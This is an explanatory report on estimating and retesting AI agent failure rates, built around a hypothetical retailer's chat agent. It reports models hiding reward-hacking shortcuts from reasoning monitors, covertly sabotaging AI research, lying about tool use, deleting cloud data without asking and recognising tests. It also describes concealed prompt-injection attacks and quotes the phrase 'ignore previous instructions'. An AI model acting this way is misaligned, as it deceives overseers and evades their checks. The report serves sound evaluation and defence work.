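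A tester who finds no failures may also want to prove that failure is possible. The Clopper–Pearson interval can't prove this, because its lower end is zero when a test finds no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches the tree of possible replies to a prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The total cannot exceed the true failure probability, since any harmful replies the search missed would only add to the total. For one request about explosives, ordinary sampling from Llama 3.2 3B gave an interval of 0 to 4.9 percent, while the search proved a probability of at least 6 in 10 million. Together, these bounds still leave a nearly 100,000-fold range for the true value.

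Estimates of rare events can be too low or too high. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, in small models, some methods return zero when their search finds no failure, while others tend to overestimate. They recommend choosing a method based on which error would do more harm. For a leak of bank details, the retailer would presumably prefer an overestimate.

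### When an attacker chooses the queries

All these estimates depend on where the queries come from, and an attacker can change that. In the retailer's forecast, the riskiest query in 100,000 leaks the code 2 percent of the time. If ordinary customers send it once in 100,000 chats, it will hardly ever cause a leak. A reseller who finds it can send it 500 times, and could then expect about ten leaks and would almost certainly get at least one. If the reseller then posts the query on a forum, it will no longer be rare.

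Jones and colleagues used queries that were attempts at misuse, but the attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. They leave adaptive attackers and other changes in the queries to future work. Sampling more queries from the original source doesn't solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two sources of queries are very similar overall, their worst cases can differ by any amount once the number of queries is large enough.

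Importance sampling has the same limit, because it estimates the risk of a given query and not of queries the tester never considered. Even harmless-looking changes in wording can change the risk. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 percent of the original requests, and to 61 percent when they used the riskiest rewrite of each.

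They also used estimates from 30 percent of the rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so most requests had versions in both parts. The result is therefore better evidence for forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests than about a new kind of attack.

The retailer therefore needs separate claims for customers and attackers. For ordinary customers, 2,995 independent chats without a leak would support a claim that the agent leaks the staff code in fewer than one chat in 1,000. A claim of fewer than one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 such chats to meet the same standard. The retailer could instead test a filter that blocks replies containing the code. For resellers, it should report the number of fresh campaigns, the budget for each, and how often the same attacker broke the weakened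 agent.

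## Retesting after a fix: when attacks and failures become harder to detect

Suppose the retailer releases its agent, sets up a monitor that reads every chat for leaks, and has the developer train away the worst weaknesses. Two months later, the monitor is recording half as many attacks. The agent may be safer. But resellers may have moved to methods that the monitor usually misses, or the training may have removed the remarks that revealed failures. Or the agent may behave better only in situations that resemble the developer's tests. The count could fall for any of these reasons, so the retest has to distinguish between them.

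### Attackers keep what gets past the defence

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described the attackers' side of this in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), a paper on spam filters. Filters are usually trained on the assumption that future mail will resemble past mail, but spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts blocking them. The paper models this as a game in which disguising a message costs the spammer something, if only because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore disguises a message only if the filter would otherwise block it and the cheapest disguise that works costs less than the message will earn. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that anticipates these disguises, and in their experiments it did much better than one trained in the standard way.

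Some attackers will give up because no disguise is worth the effort, while others will switch to a different kind of attack. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Enders and Sandler found such a switch in terrorism records. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but there were more kidnappings and other hostage-takings that the detectors could not prevent. Enders and Sandler could count the attacks that replaced hijackings because kidnappings are reported in the news, but the retailer may have no record of an attack its monitor missed.

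Suppose resellers attack the agent 100 times in March. Eighty attacks are overt (made openly in the chat) and 20 are covert (hidden in material the agent reads). The monitor catches 90 percent of the overt attacks and 30 percent of the covert ones. By May the resellers have noticed what gets through, and they make 20 overt attacks and 60 covert ones.

| | March: made | Caught | Missed | May: made | Caught | Missed |
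|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 80 | 72 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Covert | 20 | 6 | 14 | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 22 | 80 | 36 | 44 |

Recorded attacks fell by more than half while missed attacks doubled. The monitor still catches each type of attack at the same rate as in March, but its overall catch rate fell from 78 to 45 percent because the mix shifted toward types it catches less often. Staff who still assumed a 78 percent catch rate would estimate from the 36 recorded attacks that there had been about 46 in total, when there were 80.

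Splitting the log by type would have given staff a warning sign, since the number of covert attacks caught tripled from 6 to 18. Staff can also estimate the catch rate for each type by making their own attacks and counting how many the monitor flags. Dividing the catches by those rates gives 18/0.9 = 20 overt attacks and 18/0.3 = 60 covert ones, which recovers the true total. But if the covert catch rate could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent, the 18 catches could represent anywhere from 45 to 90 attacks. The estimate also assumes that the staff's covert attacks are about as hard to spot as the resellers'.

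### Training that removes the warning sign

A failure can become harder to detect even without an attacker. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended, such as altering a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

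Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small run that was not part of any production model, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

These two percentages are easy to misread. The 61 percent fall is in how often certain words appeared, and the same passage of Google's report says that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. If the number of openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61 percent, the total would have fallen by about 46 percent and the unmentioned ones would have risen by about 77 percent, so the penalty would look like a partial success. The table works out both versions from a starting point of 100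 shortcuts, with rounded figures.

| | Start of training | End, if openly discussed shortcuts fell 61% | End, if all shortcuts rose 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 88.8 | 34.6 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 19.8 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 54.5 | 126 |

The last column fits Google's account better, although signs of shortcuts are only a proxy for the number taken. If that account is right, the model took more shortcuts than before, including about four times as many that it didn't mention. Unmentioned shortcuts increased in both versions, so the dispute over denominators affects only whether the penalty did any good.

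Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Remarks about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

For example, suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average, and the grader deducts 2 points for every shortcut it detects. If the grader detects only shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, an open shortcut earns −1 and a silent one earns 1. Training reinforces whatever earns most, so silent shortcuts become more common. If the grader also inspects the finished work and detects a silent shortcut with probability q, that shortcut earns 1 − 2q on average, and honest work earns more once q is above 0.3. The penalty therefore has to depend, at least some of the time, on the shortcut itself rather than on whether the reasoning mentions it. In Google's run, about one shortcut in nine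 was already silent at the start, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce.

Developers have reason to be tempted by this kind of penalty. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), named after the "chain of thought" that a model writes before answering, found that a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch far more cheating on coding tasks than one that sees only actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was light. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* reports from the same work that, under enough pressure, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intent. thezvi's rule is to train only on the final output and never on the signal used to find misbehaviour. OpenAI's result suggests that this rule is stricter than necessary, but a developer can't easily tell when light pressure has become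 heavy, because the monitor reports fewer problems either way.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. In the most recent, according to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the training reward, and the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This might help explain why Opus 4.6 remarked less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but identified tests more often when asked, though exposure alone doesn't show that the reward discouraged such remarks. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on readable reasoning, which limits the damage to its published claims.

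### Training on cases like the test

A model can also learn to behave well in the test without learning to behave well elsewhere. The test result is then accurate but may not apply to other situations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the test score as the target.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 on invented dilemmas that tempt a model to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model gave in 22 percent of the time. The researchers then generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered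 it to about 1 percent.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They had already used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

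Direct training is still reasonable for a narrow fault, such as Kutasov and colleagues' example of susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. If the retailer's agent mistakes one supplier's invoice number for a staff login, the developer can train on that specific mistake. A willingness to hand over codes to anyone who sounds important is a broader problem, and the blackmail test was meant to represent that kind of problem.

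### Attacks that leave no sign in the reply

The Gray Swan contest, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of 13 models, tested whether prompt injections can succeed without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's 41 scenarios, in which an agent reads material that the attacker partly controls. In most of them, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and then give the user a reply that showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Seven scenarios used only the program, so a few of the successful attacks may have been visible to the user.

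Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2 percent, with rates from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict. They asked for one on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8 percent of those succeeded.

The contest also gives some idea of how often a harmful action stays hidden from a tester who reads only the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also passed the check on the reply. Opus 4.5 took it in no more than about 3 percent of attempts, and 24 percent of those passed. Both pass rates may be too high for attacks in general, because participants had little reason to submit an attempt after reading a reply that revealed the harmful action.

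The contest shows that concealed attacks are possible against all 13 models. It does not show that testing or better defences led attackers to use concealment, because the rules required it and no comparison group attacked the same scenarios without that rule. The rates are also not forecasts of everyday risk. Participants saw the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

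Models can also conceal a failure that no attacker asked for. Anthropic found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Anthropic treats the model's written reasoning in such cases with caution and also examines what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. A retest that relies on the agent's own account of its actions would be poorly suited to finding such failures.

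### When a fix still reduces total harm

A fix can still be worth keeping after attackers adapt to it. In the reseller example, missed attacks doubled to 44 between March and May, but without the monitor all 100 of March's attacks would have got through, and the resellers would have had no reason to change their methods. If each attack does about the same damage, missing 44 is much better than missing 100.

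Whether more attacks are missed after attackers shift depends on how many of them switch to covert attacks. Sixty overt attacks disappeared between March and May. The monitor would have missed 6 of those, but it misses 70% of new covert attacks. Missed attacks therefore rise only if more than about one in seven of the lost overt attacks returns as a covert one. In the example, 40 of the 60 did. If covert attacks took much more skill or time, as Dalvi and colleagues' costs would suggest for some attackers, perhaps only five would have returned, and missed attacks would have fallen from 22 to about 20.

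Based on the same figures, the next priority should be catching more covert attacks. Raising their catch rate from 30 to 80 percent would cut May's missed attacks from 44 to 14, while catching every overt attack would only cut the total to 42.

Training can also produce real improvement. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. They also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training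 persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The contest results don't suggest that failures are always harder to detect in more robust models. Among the Claude models, the share of harmful actions that also passed the check on the reply was 42 percent for Haiku 4.5, 37 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 24 percent for Opus 4.5, so the model that failed least often also had the smallest share of failures that passed this check. Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern, with 38 percent for the more robust Nova 2 Lite and 33 percent for Nova 1 Premier. These figures compare different models, not the same model before and after a fix, but they are a reason to measure whether each fix makes failures harder to detect instead of assuming it does.

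### Designing the retest

The retailer should rerun its successful attacks on the old and fixed versions of the agent side by side. Testing only the fixed version can make a useless fix look good, because an attack that worked once may fail the next time by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where attacks repeated relatively often, they report only that at least half succeeded again. If half of the retailer's old attacks would have failed on the unchanged agent, a fix that did nothing would appear to stop half of them.

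Staff should also withhold whole types of attack from the developer, not just some of the wordings. They might sort their attacks into eight types by route and method, choose three at random, and keep every example of those three out of training and out of meetings about the fix. Choosing at random stops them from holding out only the types they already expect the agent to handle.

Old attacks become less useful as the agent improves. Of the 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected for later testing, 344 originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5. The whole collection succeeded 2.5 percent of the time against Opus, while the 44 attacks collected against Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the other models. A list built up over several versions of the retailer's agent will probably consist mostly of attacks that beat the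 weaker versions. Staff therefore also need new attacks developed against the fixed agent, especially since adaptive attackers broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

To count concealed failures, staff need a check that doesn't depend on the monitor. They could give every test chat its own working staff code, so that any code that reaches an attacker can be matched to the chat it came from. A leak then counts as visible if the monitor flags it and concealed if only the code reveals it. Suppose staff send the same 500 attacks of known types and the same 500 of held-out types to both versions, with these results:

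| Leaks | Old version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Known types, visible | 40 | 5 |
| Known types, concealed | 10 | 9 |
| Held-out types, visible | 30 | 18 |
| Held-out types, concealed | 12 | 26 |

The fix reduced visible leaks by two thirds, from 70 to 23. It reduced total leaks, including concealed ones, from 92 to 58, and all of that improvement came from the types the developer had seen. On the held-out types, total leaks rose slightly, from 42 to 44, and concealed leaks rose from 12 to 26. If the attacks are independent, an increase in concealed leaks that large would arise by chance only 2 or 3 percent of the time. Resellers' choices can't explain it, because both versions faced identical attacks. The developer should check whether the training penalised the agent for mentioning the code rather than for giving it away.

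This part of the retest also can't detect displacement, because staff decided how many attacks of each type to send. A second part should give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time and let them choose their own methods. One group should attack the old version and a similar group the fixed one. Staff can then compare which types of attack each group chose, how many leaks it caused and how many the monitor missed. Both groups should be free to choose whether to hide their attacks, so that any difference in concealment comes from the fix and not from the rules.

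Finally, the retailer needs an audit that nobody uses to choose between fixes. Kutasov and colleagues develop their fixes by checking whether each one improves results on a held-out test, which is much better than training on that test. But a held-out test becomes less reliable as developers repeatedly use it to choose fixes. Suppose a developer tries ten fixes that have no effect, leaving a true leak rate of 10 percent, and measures each with 100 independent attacks. The lowest of the ten results will average about 5.7 percent, and the developer will choose that fix. A fresh audit of that version would give about 10 percent.

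An outside tester could keep this audit and run it once, on the version the retailer intends to release. The developer should receive the overall rates for visible and concealed leaks but not the attacks themselves. If the result leads to another round of training, the next audit needs new scenarios. The retailer should also repeat the audit after any substantial later training, even if it is unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that developed fixes for ten kinds of failure, and notes that nobody had tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

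## Predicting how often a failure will occur after release

A new audit by an outside tester can show the retailer whether the fixed agent resists the tester's attacks better than the old one did. The retailer can't use the result to predict how many leaks will occur next month, because customers will send different messages from the tester's.

Suppose half of the retailer's original 200 messages were plain requests and half used role-play, and that 1 of the plain requests and 7 of the role-plays worked. In real use, 2 percent of chats contain a plain request of this kind, 0.1 percent contain role-play, and the rest are about deliveries and lamps. The leak rate in use is a weighted average:

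rate in use = Σ (share of chats of each type) × (leak rate for that type)

The first two types contribute 0.02 × 1% + 0.001 × 7%, or 27 leaks per 100,000 chats. The test provides no data on the other 97.9 percent of chats. The total stays at 27 if the agent never leaks in them, but rises to about 1,006 if it leaks in 1 percent of them. Adding plain requests and role-plays to the test wouldn't narrow this range.

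A test that finds no failures has the same weakness. Kaur points out that a model can pass every test prompt and still fail in nearly all real conversations, if its failures occur on inputs that are rare in the test but common in use. The upper bound from such a test therefore applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test prompts. To extend it to real use, the tester has to assume some link between the two, for example that the test prompts are a random sample of what users send.

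### How far attack benchmarks are from ordinary use

That assumption is false for two of the best-known benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real user queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M, using one similarity measure based on words and another based on a neural network's representation of sentences. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries.

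The comparison covers ordinary users but not attackers. A benchmark could differ greatly from everyday queries and still resemble real attacks, which is what its designers want. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether benchmarks resemble them, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Failure rates can be much higher on hard tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy on 17.8 percent of a set of challenging prompts, which OpenAI had built around cases that earlier models handled badly. On a sample meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, the estimate was 0.056 percent of turns, about 300 times lower. Dividing other hard-test scores by 300 would predict real rates only if the ratio stayed the same across models and kinds of failure.

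### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a more direct method, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it, including the old model's reply.
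2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count the cases. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

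The link between test and use is now the assumption that next month's users will send much the same messages as last month's.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 categories, from disallowed content such as harassment to misleading behaviour such as inventing a tool's results. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts in April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes.

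### Direction and size of the forecasts

The simplest thing to predict is whether a failure will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with the challenging prompts, which cover only nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, that gives 27 changes to predict:

| Change in the real rate | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
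| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation correctly predicted all four large changes, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted two. Neither method did much better than chance on small changes, which matter less.

The challenging prompts missed six large changes, three of which concerned extremism. None of the four models failed on the extremism prompts, so the score stayed the same while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. A fixed conversion from scores on challenging prompts to real rates would have failed here too.

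Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7. The errors for individual categories varied widely, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
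|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was nearly exact, even though the real rate had tripled. In the last three rows, the forecast was below GPT-5.2's real rate, and the real rate then rose. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast.

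Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its advantage in the categories that changed more is a real strength, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

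To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated conditions or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from this difference. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The researchers suspected that the error came from a difference in how they sampled replies, which they have since fixed. But when OpenAI repeated the check on GPT-5.5 for its GPT-5.6 system card, the median error was still 1.5-fold. OpenAI therefore compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of the old model, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. The comparison supports a relative claim, such as "about 30 percent less misrepresentation of completed work", better than it supports any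 absolute rate.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and services it used have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judging model pairs of one real and one simulated run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test used about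 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts for agents are accurate. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

The method also gives models fewer signs that they are being tested, at least in chat. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the runs in every group of conventional tests. The format of the conventional tests, such as exam-style questions, often revealed that they were tests.

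This advantage may be shrinking for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may be due to Astra rather than the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge test, in which the simulated run passed as real 42.6 percent of the time. But Astra may recognize simulations that a judge misses.

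Over the same 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model expressed awareness of being tested. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the gap could therefore be misbehaviour by Astra that the monitor missed.

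### What outside evaluators can do with public data

Only the developer has recent users' conversations with its models, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the resulting rates with the real rates in ChatGPT.

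The public data gave rough predictions. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95 percent were within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often not accurate enough to tell which of two similar models is safer. In the main study, predictions from WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time.

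The results were weakest in six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work, because it dates from 2023 and 2024 and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

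An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to estimate, to within an order of magnitude, how often an OpenAI model fails in ordinary chat. Nobody has published a comparison with private data for other companies' models, which would show how large the error is for them. WildChat might suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, their ranking was almost identical to the Petri ranking. But the judge was GPT-5.4, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". Using o3 as a second judge produced nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the concern remains.

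### Where the forecasts break down

A sample can't detect failures below a certain frequency, which OpenAI puts at about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments. Extrapolating from near misses may help predict somewhat rarer failures.

Users may also change their behaviour when the model changes. If the retailer's new agent can issue refunds and the old one couldn't, last month's chats will contain hardly any attempts to get a fraudulent refund. In the GPT-5.4 study, differences between old and new conversations caused only modest errors, but each model was a fairly small step from the last. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The method replays only a single reply, so it misses how a customer would respond to it, though in early trials longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

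The problem is worse with attackers, because the attacks in past chats were aimed at the old agent. The ChatGPT sample also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's API, so it missed any attacks made through those routes. A low predicted failure rate based on past traffic is therefore not evidence that the new agent can withstand an adaptive attacker.

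OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grading instructions and checked its own forecasts. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all leaks both times, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

Registering the forecasts in advance let outsiders check them. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two errors in their analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation, and they published both the original and corrected results. In the next round, OpenAI said it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates because it had changed its simulation so much after that model. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old simulation and grader until the check is complete. An outside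 body could also hold the forecasts and run the grading.

### Hard tests, representative tests or both

The retailer should use a representative test to estimate how many leaks ordinary customers will cause. Suppose staff replay 20,000 of last month's chats with the new agent and confirm 12 leaks. The forecast is 60 leaks per 100,000 chats, with a 95 percent interval of 31 to 105 if the chats are independent. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, so staff should also replay the old agent's chats with the old agent and compare the resulting leak rates with those in its logs to see how far off the simulation is.

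A hard test is better for resellers, for new features that no past chat has used, and for failures that would be serious even once in ten million chats. The report should give its score as the success rate of a stated attacker and should not convert it to leaks per month.

Choosing between two versions of the agent may require both measurements. Suppose version A leaks in 60 of 100,000 replayed chats and the adaptive attacker achieves 5 percent of its goals against it, while the figures for version B are 150 chats and 2 percent. Averaging the two scores would be meaningless. Since version A leaks less to ordinary customers and version B leaks less to resellers, the retailer has to work out which group's leaks would cost it more.

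## Estimating real-world harm from test results

To work out whether leaks to ordinary customers or to resellers would cost it more, the retailer has to convert leak rates into money. It can replay last month's chats to predict how often ordinary customers will get the staff code, but it cannot use them to predict how many resellers will try to get the code next year or how much furniture they will buy with it.

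A simple estimate of harm multiplies the links of a chain:

expected harm per year = attempts × share that reach the system × share that succeed × share that nobody stops afterwards × cost of each success

An adversarial test estimates the share of attempts that succeed, and only for the attacker and conditions in the test. It does not estimate the number of attempts, which is the number of attackers times the average number of attempts each one makes.

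### A chain with numbers

Suppose the retailer gives its agent a new feature that reads other shops' pages, compares prices and places orders. The agent visits a million pages a day across all customers. One page in 100,000 contains a malicious instruction, and these instructions hijack the agent 0.2 percent of the time. The agent therefore reads ten malicious pages a day, which leads to about seven hijacks a year. Staff cancel 80 percent of the hijacked orders in time, and each of the others costs $500.

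| | This year | A worse year |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits a day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious pages | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 5% |
| Hijacks a year | about 7 | about 1,800 |
| Hijacked orders cancelled in time | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of each of the others | $500 | $500 |
| Expected loss a year | about $730 | about $182,500 |

In the worse year, malicious pages are ten times as common and succeed 25 times as often, so the expected loss is 250 times as high. The two increases could well happen together, because attackers have more reason to plant instructions when more of them work. A success rate of 5 percent is also plausible, since 4.7 percent of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark of strong, pre-selected attacks.

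Seven hijacks a year is an average, and the yearly count could vary a lot because an instruction that works on one visit will probably work on the next. The retailer might have several years with no hijacks and then one with fifty.

Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. If each of the five terms in the formula could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of about 12. Measuring the success rate perfectly would lower that only to about 9, so the retailer may learn more by studying the other terms than by paying for a bigger red-team test.

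### How common malicious pages are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Reviewers then separated real instructions to AI systems from tutorials and articles about such instructions.

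The study reports 15,387 confirmed injections, but 3,312 of these came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched them for suspicious phrases, so there is no count of clean pages from which to calculate a rate. The other 12,075 injections came from Common Crawl, where they appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

That is close to the rate in the retailer's example, but most of these injections would do the retailer little harm. More than half were instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content from AI companies or to expose bots. Only 157 were meant to inject commands, such as one to delete a database, and 13 were meant to extract secrets.

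The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as "malicious". Commands and attempts to steal secrets appeared on at most 151 pages, which is fewer than one in 7.9 million even if all of them were in Common Crawl. At that rate, if 0.2 percent of attacks succeed, the retailer should expect about one hijack every eleven years. If it also worries about pages that promote a rival's products, it has to add to the count some of the 1,257 pages that tried to manipulate reputations.

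The rate of injections per page also differs from the rate per visit, because agents visit some pages more than others. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular sites, where an agent might spend much of its time. But shopping sites had higher rates even among popular sites, and a serious attacker would choose pages that agents are likely to read.

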